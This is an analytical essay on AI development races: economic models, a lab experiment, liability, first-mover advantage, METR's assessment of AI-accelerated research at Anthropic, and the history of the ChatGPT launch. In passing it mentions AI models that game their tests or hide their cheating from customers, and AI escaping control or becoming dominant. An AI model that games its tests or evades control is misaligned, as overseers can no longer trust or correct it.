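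The percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which few people believe about any real lab, and nobody knows how to measure enmity or μ. The model also treats safety as a single choice, whereas a real lab makes thousands of decisions over many years and can reverse them. The comparisons are more useful than the percentages themselves, especially the finding that the size of the lead matters so much.

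### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single choice of safety with a limited budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

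Their main result is that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry as a whole to spend more on speed and less on safety, and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

If a single firm controlled all the computing power, the only benefit of moving some of it from safety to speed would be reaching AGI sooner. A firm with rivals would also raise its chance of beating them, so speed is worth more to it, though the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change in who wins. Safety is also worth less to a firm with rivals. If only the winner's precautions count, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of ten equal firms has a 90% chance that its safety work will make no difference.

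Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, the number of firms beyond which a firm can no longer expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Firms still race above that size, although AGI has become so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value even for the winner.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for every firm. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the risk of catastrophe, and its expected payoff is −200. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 80 after allowing for the risk, which raises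 its expected payoff to −184, so every firm stays in. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that because a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The example assumes that the race is equally dangerous with or without the firm. If the firm's withdrawal would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to below 18.4%, the firm should drop out for purely selfish reasons. A company that says its participation makes no difference is claiming that A, the risk it adds, is zero, which may be wrong.

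In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are fewer firms than the critical size, each can spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk can fall. When there are more, extra resources raise the risk. A government that restricts chips to make AI safer could therefore increase the risk if only two or three firms are in the race. Depending on the conditions, the model supports remedies such as mergers, binding commitments, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor.

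Bueno de Mesquita thinks the results also help explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to move as fast as its rivals. This explanation fits how quickly Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. But it doesn't show whether a particular executive is sincere, since a selfish executive and a public-spirited one could want the same rule.

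*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, real options theory, which economists use to value the freedom to wait before investing. Waiting is normally valuable because the investor learns more, but it is worth much less in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. The paper finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as early as they can despite an expected loss. A greater risk of catastrophe enlarges this region instead of deterring firms, because coming second offers no protection from the catastrophe. Holding firms liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize, reduces the incentive to rush.

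Models differ on whether each additional competitor makes a race more dangerous. An earlier model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), assumes that some unknown level of unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival. In that model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the fragmentation result, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions. The fragmentation result assumes a fixed pool of resources split among more competitors, whereas a new lab usually brings new money. Both models imply that having one rival is more dangerous than having none.

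### An AI race in the laboratory

In some models, enough danger does make developers careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can skip safety to work faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their own gains. If skipping safety makes them 1.5 times as fast and everybody does it, they collect prizes 1.5 times as quickly but keep them only if they avoid the setback. As a group, they are better off being safe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, where p is the chance of a setback, so p must be above one third.

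The calculation is different for a single developer. If its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer averages a quarter of the prize, because it gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages three quarters, because it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It also moves 1.5 times as fast. Cutting corners is therefore the better choice for it unless p is above 78%.

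In short races for a huge prize, the developers' private and collective interests conflict only when the risk of a disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development best for the developers as a group, and above it self-interest is enough to keep developers safe. Their model counts only the developers' gains and losses. It leaves out the public, for whom a 30% chance of a disaster might be terrible even if it is a good gamble for the companies.

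Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested ideas like these on real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each participant playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them forward one step, and an Unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

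The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% set by the pair's group. Losers faced no setback, however often they had played Unsafe.

The researchers registered their two main hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. The data supported neither. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

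The payoffs may partly explain the first failure. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, one Unsafe move carried only a 10% risk. The difference between the groups was therefore small for anyone who wanted to play Unsafe just enough to win.

The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the early data. Its members played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. A caption in the paper reports the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions support this direction. So private risk seems to matter a little, at least when it is very low.

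The researchers also ran exploratory analyses to look for patterns they had not predicted. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In a simple version, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played it. Participants seemed to respond much more to their opponent's behavior than to the danger itself.

This finding doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because people's choices depend on everything that has happened in a game. Some pairs may also have been more reckless than others from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a different regression that allowed for such differences, the estimated effect of the rival's move on a participant who had just played Safe fell by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

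The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After both players played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the participant's first move. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. In the simple version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The researchers also built a model in which a few simple strategies compete, and it reproduced the broad pattern of results. But they chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the match adds little evidence.

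The experiment makes it more plausible that a visible lapse at one lab would encourage lapses at others, even if nobody involved enjoys taking risks. A manager who sees a competitor release a model after a week of testing may feel much as these participants did. But the experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one.

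Companies also differ from online volunteers playing for a small reward. They decide slowly, in groups, and with legal advice. They can lose customers and staff, and they often can't see how much safety work a rival has done. In the experiment, the danger threatened only the player who had taken the risk, while a serious AI accident could kill people with no connection to the company. People differ in whether they would be more careful with strangers' lives or with their own winnings.

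### Does safety pay for itself?

A more basic weakness of the models is that they treat safety as a cost with no commercial return. If safer products sold better, a company could spend more on safety and still win the race.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote at OpenAI in 2019, describes three commercial reasons companies in most industries make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish them. Drug companies, for example, race to be first but do not generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs too expensive to sell. A race to the bottom can still happen in such an industry, but it stops at a level of safety most people accept.

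They expected these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can punish only the failures they notice. A business whose coding assistant deletes its files will complain and may switch to a competitor, but it has no way of knowing whether the assistant would help a stranger make a biological weapon. It also may not care much, because the victims would be other people. Kolt (2024), in a law review article on catastrophic AI risks, similarly concludes that market forces are unlikely to deal with these risks, because companies don't bear the cost of harms spread across society.

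Concern for reputation has the same limitation. It gives companies a good reason to prevent frequent, embarrassing mistakes, but a much weaker one to prevent a disaster that has never happened and may never happen. A lab's reputation would suffer only after a catastrophe, too late to serve as a warning.

Courts can hold developers liable for harms to people who never bought the product. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that the fear of expensive judgments can push AI developers toward better safety practices. It also argues that lawsuits should play only a supporting role, and that government regulation would be the better choice if only one were possible. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it has, which would be only a fraction of the damage. Askell and colleagues add that some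 harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too widespread for a court to blame on any one company.

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause may not be right either, because they receive only part of the benefit they create, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition*. Suppose customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, so that a company receives a quarter of the benefit. In their model, a company with no competitors then releases its product at the right time for society if it has to pay for a quarter of the harm, and is too cautious if it has to pay for more.

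Choi and colleagues consider two competing firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it privately first. If being early brings a large enough share of the market, both may release too soon, even when the law has set their liability correctly. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because their products are then likely to be both safe or both unsafe. A firm whose product turns out well can expect its rival's to turn out well too, so it has more to gain from having entered early. Frontier labs build their models in much the same way, so this probably applies to them.

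Competition can also make firms wait too long. When private testing reveals little, each firm would like the other to release first and find out whether the technology is safe, so both may wait longer than is good for them jointly. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the firms in the model go from rushing to waiting for each other, and finally to a point where neither would release early even without competition. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one bad period and prevent any further harm. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot much better than an AI that has escaped its developers' control.

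The remaining objection is that safety work can make a better product. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum page about the model by Armstrong and colleagues, argued that developers will need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. A lot of alignment work clearly does improve the product. A model that passes its tests by exploiting flaws in them writes bad code, and customers who want good code will pay for one that doesn't. As AI agents do longer jobs with less supervision, customers have more to lose when an agent ignores instructions, so companies have more reason to prevent it.

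Askell and colleagues had already allowed for this. Their argument requires only that, beyond some point, another hour of safety work helps a company less than an hour spent on something else. Companies will do profitable safety work anyway, and competition may even encourage it. A race puts pressure on companies to cut the rest, such as looking for rare but catastrophic failures, protecting a model from theft by a foreign government, or delaying a release because of an ambiguous test result. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, s is best understood as this unprofitable safety work.

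Nobody knows what share of safety work is unprofitable. If it is small, models of the race exaggerate the danger of competition. But the profitable work may be less helpful than it looks, because customers reward AI systems that appear to behave well. A developer can satisfy them by training a system to stop cheating, or by training it until its cheating is too subtle for them to notice. Finding out which has happened takes slow research that brings in little money.

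To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They say they don't find this plausible, because the people who run and work for AI companies care about what their products do to others. They also warn that treating companies as purely selfish can make them so.

Decent motives help, but they don't remove the problem. *Racing to the Precipice* models teams that consider a disaster at least as bad as any other outcome and would each take every precaution if they had no rivals. With a competitor close behind, they still accept a large chance of disaster, because each would rather take the risk itself than leave it to another team.

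## How much being first would decide

The first-arrival argument, like the model by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that the outcome depends on which developer comes first. In most industries, being first has little effect on safety. For example, the first airline to fly a well-built plane can't stop another from crashing a badly built one.

Suppose again that a careless developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 15% chance. If only the first system matters, the risk is 5 percentage points lower when the careful developer wins. Now suppose that the loser finishes three months later, with a system just as dangerous as if it had come first. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, so the total risk is 32% whoever wins. If the careless developer had no other competitors, the careful one has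 raised the risk from 20% to 32% by competing.

### What a winner might gain

A first-mover advantage is whatever a company gains by arriving before its competitors. The term usually refers to a lasting market lead. The early company attracts customers, who find switching inconvenient, and uses their money to improve its products.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage large enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition. A developer with such an advantage could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, or could become a dictator.

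Winning might also bring a safety window, a period in which only the leader's safety choices matter because nobody else has a system capable of causing the catastrophe. A careless leader could still cause a disaster during the window, but a careful one could learn to control such systems, give the method to its rivals and help governments prepare. If this work cut the danger from the careless system in the example from 20% to 10%, the total risk would fall from 32% to 23.5% without the leader having to dominate anybody.

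The argument for being first holds only if the lead gives a lab enough power to stop its rivals (a decisive strategic advantage) or enough time to work on safety before they catch up (a safety window). A market lead can bring in money for chips and give a lab more influence, but a company with 80% of the customers cannot stop a small competitor's system from escaping.

Most of the evidence about being early is commercial, and even commercially the advantage looks weak. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times, though OpenAI had started years earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that models anyone can download could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. It also described a fear that AI models will become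 a commodity, so similar that nobody earns much from selling them. These findings count against a lasting market lead, but they are weak evidence about domination or safety windows, because no company has yet built a system that could bring either.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Its newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points were worth around four months of progress. But on November 17, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

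Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, just below the leaders.

Differences of a few points mean little. Epoch has published scores of both 166 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, a discrepancy as large as many of the gaps between companies. The ranking also depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found a similar pattern on a different benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being bad at software engineering. A lab that wants AI to speed up its own research may care more about software engineering than about the overall score.

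The gap to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, is larger. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity, which is probably the more important measure for a country worried about cyberattacks.

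All these figures leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real leads could be larger or smaller.

Distillation helps followers keep up. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the expense of working out how to produce good answers itself. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this.

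But a rival can distill only a model it can query. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, though it then gives up the sales. Distillation therefore helps rivals close a market lead much more than a hidden lead in AI research, which is the kind that might bring a safety window or a decisive strategic advantage.

### How a short lead could grow

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another and both will follow the same path. The leader builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. In the three months before the follower has an equally good model, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six. It uses the results to build a still better research assistant. If research eventually runs at ten times the old pace, the three-month lead will equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

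A lab three months behind the leader will reach the same models three months later and get the same acceleration from them. Recursive self-improvement can therefore turn a short lead into a large difference in ability without making the lead any longer. The lead lengthens only if the leader has some further advantage, such as using its better models to earn money for more chips.

Compute is one thing that could stop this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why even a very large increase in researchers' speed produces only a modest increase in overall progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress, because the average of 1 and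 3 is 2.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones need more work. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

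Under the same assumptions, the limit could become severe. For overall progress to move at four times the old pace, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labor even before allowing for diminishing returns. AI might supply that much labor, because a company can run many copies of a good model. But the copies need chips, which the company may also want for experiments.

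Leaks could also end a lead, since a rival that steals the leader's model or learns its methods can catch up months sooner. A follower with more chips could overtake the leader once both have AI systems that do research well. A small lead is most likely to grow into a large one if AI labor can substitute for experiments and the leader can keep its discoveries secret.

People who study AI progress disagree about how likely it is to accelerate very rapidly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two of them about the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Even at 20%, a lab would be unwise to ignore the possibility that its lead will suddenly matter much more.

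### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

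METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The main published measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but different ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

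METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that its AI can't yet design and develop a successor entirely on its own.

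Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR about bottlenecks, the question that matters most for whether a lead would keep growing.

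There are reasons to trust METR's work. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the project, and it criticized the company openly. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety halfway through the project. That check might have shown whether the company was using its faster research to become safer or only to get further ahead.

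Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has obvious reasons to prefer secrecy, but if the explanation is true, a leak of research methods alone could shorten Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic's public statements were also an unreliable guide to its speed. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speedup above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning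 threshold. A rival or regulator relying on the public version could have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

When the pace of AI progress doubles, a three-month lead represents twice as much progress. Faster progress hasn't given Anthropic a lasting lead among publicly released models, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days of Fable's release.

### Whether a winner could dominate

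Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the likely winner shouldn't race to AGI, partly because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. They write mainly about countries.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage of being ahead may depend on the size of the capability gap. People who expect domination often imagine instead a threshold beyond which an AI system can defeat anything weaker. If the size of the gap matters, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If each level takes three months at the normal pace, a country with a three-month lead would need progress to run fifteen times as fast to get fifteen levels ahead.

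Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could keep such a large lead. Rivals could distill its models through ordinary access or steal the model files. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, people generally place AI companies at level two or three, while stopping the best-equipped governments requires level five. A government that feared imminent domination could also sabotage or bomb a data center. They don't regard any of these points as conclusive, because the leader may improve its defenses, perhaps with AI's help.

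Even a large advantage in software takes time to become military power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a better benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which need minerals, factories, energy and trained people. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, distinguishes when AI can do scientists' intellectual work from how fast physical technology then improves. A cyberattack needs fewer factories, but it would have to disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, including its nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

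Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up payoffs to show how their doubts about domination would affect a country's choices. At first, racing while the other side holds back is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so each side is tempted to race. Their doubts lower the 4 to a 3, which removes the temptation. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and someone more confident of domination would keep the 4.

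One objection is that an intelligence explosion could open a huge gap before anyone had time to steal the technology or bomb the facilities behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a country gains no power from an AI it can't control.

This is a good reply to a government that wants to dominate its rivals, but a poor one to a careful lab. If the first developer might lose control of its system, how careful that developer is matters a great deal. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself become dominant. A careful lab could prevent that during a safety window without dominating anyone, and might need only a few months to do so.

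Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that rushing to be first makes losing control more likely. That danger is real, but it belongs on the other side of the entry condition, as part of the risk the lab adds by taking part. Theft is a bigger problem for the careful lab. If someone copies its model's files on the day training finishes, the safety window closes immediately, and the thief can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

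The claim that being first matters is more plausible than the claim that the winner will rule the world. How much it matters depends mostly on how long the leader's window for safety work lasts and what the leader does with it.

### Spending a lead on safety

A lab can use its lead for safety work instead of getting further ahead. Amodei applied this idea to countries in September 2026. According to Bauschard, he argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed down more.

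How much a lead can reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead, and its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without the safety work and a 10% chance if the lab finishes it.

| Work needed | What the lab does | Its system's risk | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Finishes the work | 10% | 2 months ahead |
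| 12 months, with steady benefits | Stops after 3 months | 17.5% | Level |
| 12 months, with no benefit until the end | Stops after 3 months | 20% | Level |
| 12 months | Finishes the work | 10% | 9 months behind |

If the lab has a one-in-three chance of being first and its rivals' risk is 20%, then with the one-month job it can add up to 3.3 percentage points of risk by entering the race without doing net harm. With the twelve-month job, the limit is 0.8 points if the benefits are steady and zero if they come only at the end. These figures assume that drawing level still counts as being first, which favors the lab.

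AI might shorten the work. Suppose AI can do nine of the twelve months' work ten times as fast, but the other three months can't be shortened because they are spent watching how people use the system or waiting for a new law. The work would then take 3.9 months, still longer than the lead. Faster AI research also gives safety researchers less time with each model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, a new generation of models replaces the old one in half the time.

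A lab also has to guess how big its lead is. If its rival could be anywhere from one to five months behind, the average is three months, but a lab determined to stay ahead can safely give up less than one month of its lead. The uncertainty is especially large when both labs keep their best models secret.

On the public scores from November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was clearly ahead of the other. The leading American labs were about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, and perhaps twice that in cybersecurity, though Chinese companies may have stronger models they haven't released. If only one of the American labs spent those months on safety, it would probably fall behind the others.

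## Whether one more careful competitor speeds everyone up

A careful lab that joins the race adds some risk no matter who wins, and this added risk is the A in the entry condition. Part of it comes from smaller safety budgets, because when more firms split the same resources, they spend more on speed. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether the lab's arrival brings transformative AI forward, which would leave everyone less time to learn how to control it.

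Comparing lost time with the benefits of entry requires an estimate of how much each month of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example, a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning and no influence on its rivals could add as much as 1.67 percentage points of risk without doing net harm. If each month lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the lab could speed up the whole field by almost 17 months before it did net harm. If each month lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the limit is a little over three months.

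### How a new lab adds speed

The money a new lab raises speeds up the field only if investors would not otherwise have given it to rival labs. The Tribune's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in 2026. OpenAI has still raised billions, so Anthropic has not cut off its funding. But some of Anthropic's money may have been diverted from rivals, since Google could have spent its investment in Anthropic on its own models.

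The same goes for staff. A researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic was already building AI, but a lab with a public mission can also recruit people who would refuse to do this work for an ordinary company. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, has recommended jobs at Anthropic to talented engineers. These recruits may make the lab more careful as well as faster.

A respected lab also makes AI development as a whole more respectable. Grace (2022) argued in the influential essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that widespread disapproval could slow AI without any treaty, by affecting which jobs people take, what labs allow and what laws governments pass. People find it harder to disapprove of building dangerous AI when some of those most worried about it are building it themselves.

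Any lab can use a method that a competitor publishes. In 2017 researchers including Amodei and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a technique now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a system's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted to align AI with human wishes, but the technique also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Anthropic defended it in 2023 as genuine safety research, while acknowledging its economic value. The company also said that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tries to be careful even about demonstrations. Rivals can learn from a demonstration that an approach works, which may save them months of doubt.

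### OpenAI and the company it feared

OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to beat Google to AGI. Google already owned DeepMind, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Google therefore had the money and the methods, but it is much less clear that it would have used them as quickly without OpenAI.

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that GPT-3 shocked researchers at Google when OpenAI offered it to customers in June 2020. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until after ChatGPT. DeepMind gave the approach more resources because of GPT-3, but Meta's leaders turned down their researchers' requests. Hao concludes that no other company was willing to spend without reservation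 on larger models until ChatGPT showed that they could be popular.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gives a different account in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), saying that Google had chatbots such as LaMDA before ChatGPT and delayed releasing them over safety and reliability. Google researchers had also described an earlier chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, before GPT-3 came out. But OpenAI had been publishing its language models since 2018, so Google's progress by 2022 is poor evidence of what Google would have done without OpenAI.

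Grace warns against assuming that people will quickly develop anything valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Large language models might also have been developed later without OpenAI, which probably brought them forward by more than a few months, and on Hao's account perhaps by years.

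### ChatGPT and a rumor about Claude

In 2022, Anthropic decided to keep the first Claude for research. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote a paper that praised the decision as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

The model seems to have put pressure on OpenAI anyway. According to a 2026 Reuters investigation republished by Inside Retail, OpenAI heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to produce one as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. It had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

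The account relies on anonymous sources, but an earlier report supports it. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times, also describes a sudden order to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives worried that rivals might upstage them, and they also wanted user feedback to improve the next model. The story does not name Anthropic as the rival. Few people at OpenAI expected much from the product. Willison (2025) quotes Brockman as telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

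If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its chatbot in March, the rumor moved the launch forward by about three and a half months. That adds 0.35 points of risk at 0.1 points a month, or 1.75 points at 0.5 points a month. The higher figure alone would outweigh the entire benefit of entry in the earlier example. Both figures are upper limits, because launching a chatbot earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as much. New data centers and chip factories take years to build, even when investors are eager to fund them.

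Google declared a "code red" and rushed out many of its own AI products. It launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, and AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* judges that ChatGPT probably pushed others to release theirs. Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway, as Fortune (2025) reports. He has an obvious interest in making Google look nearly ready. But he also said that the product wasn't yet good enough for people to accept it from Google, so even by his account, a lab founded partly out of fear of Google led Google to launch sooner than it otherwise would have. Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3.

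Anthropic's restraint failed to reassure OpenAI partly because OpenAI had no reason to count on it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the danger if countries learn they are far apart, but raise it if they learn they are close, because they then have more reason to take risks. But in 2022 OpenAI lacked information about Anthropic's intentions. A credible public promise to keep Claude off the market until someone else released a similar product might have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry.

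### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic never published such a promise, though several people thought it had made one privately. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and catch up only after another company moved. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had a similar impression. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 forum discussion, recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid making the race worse.

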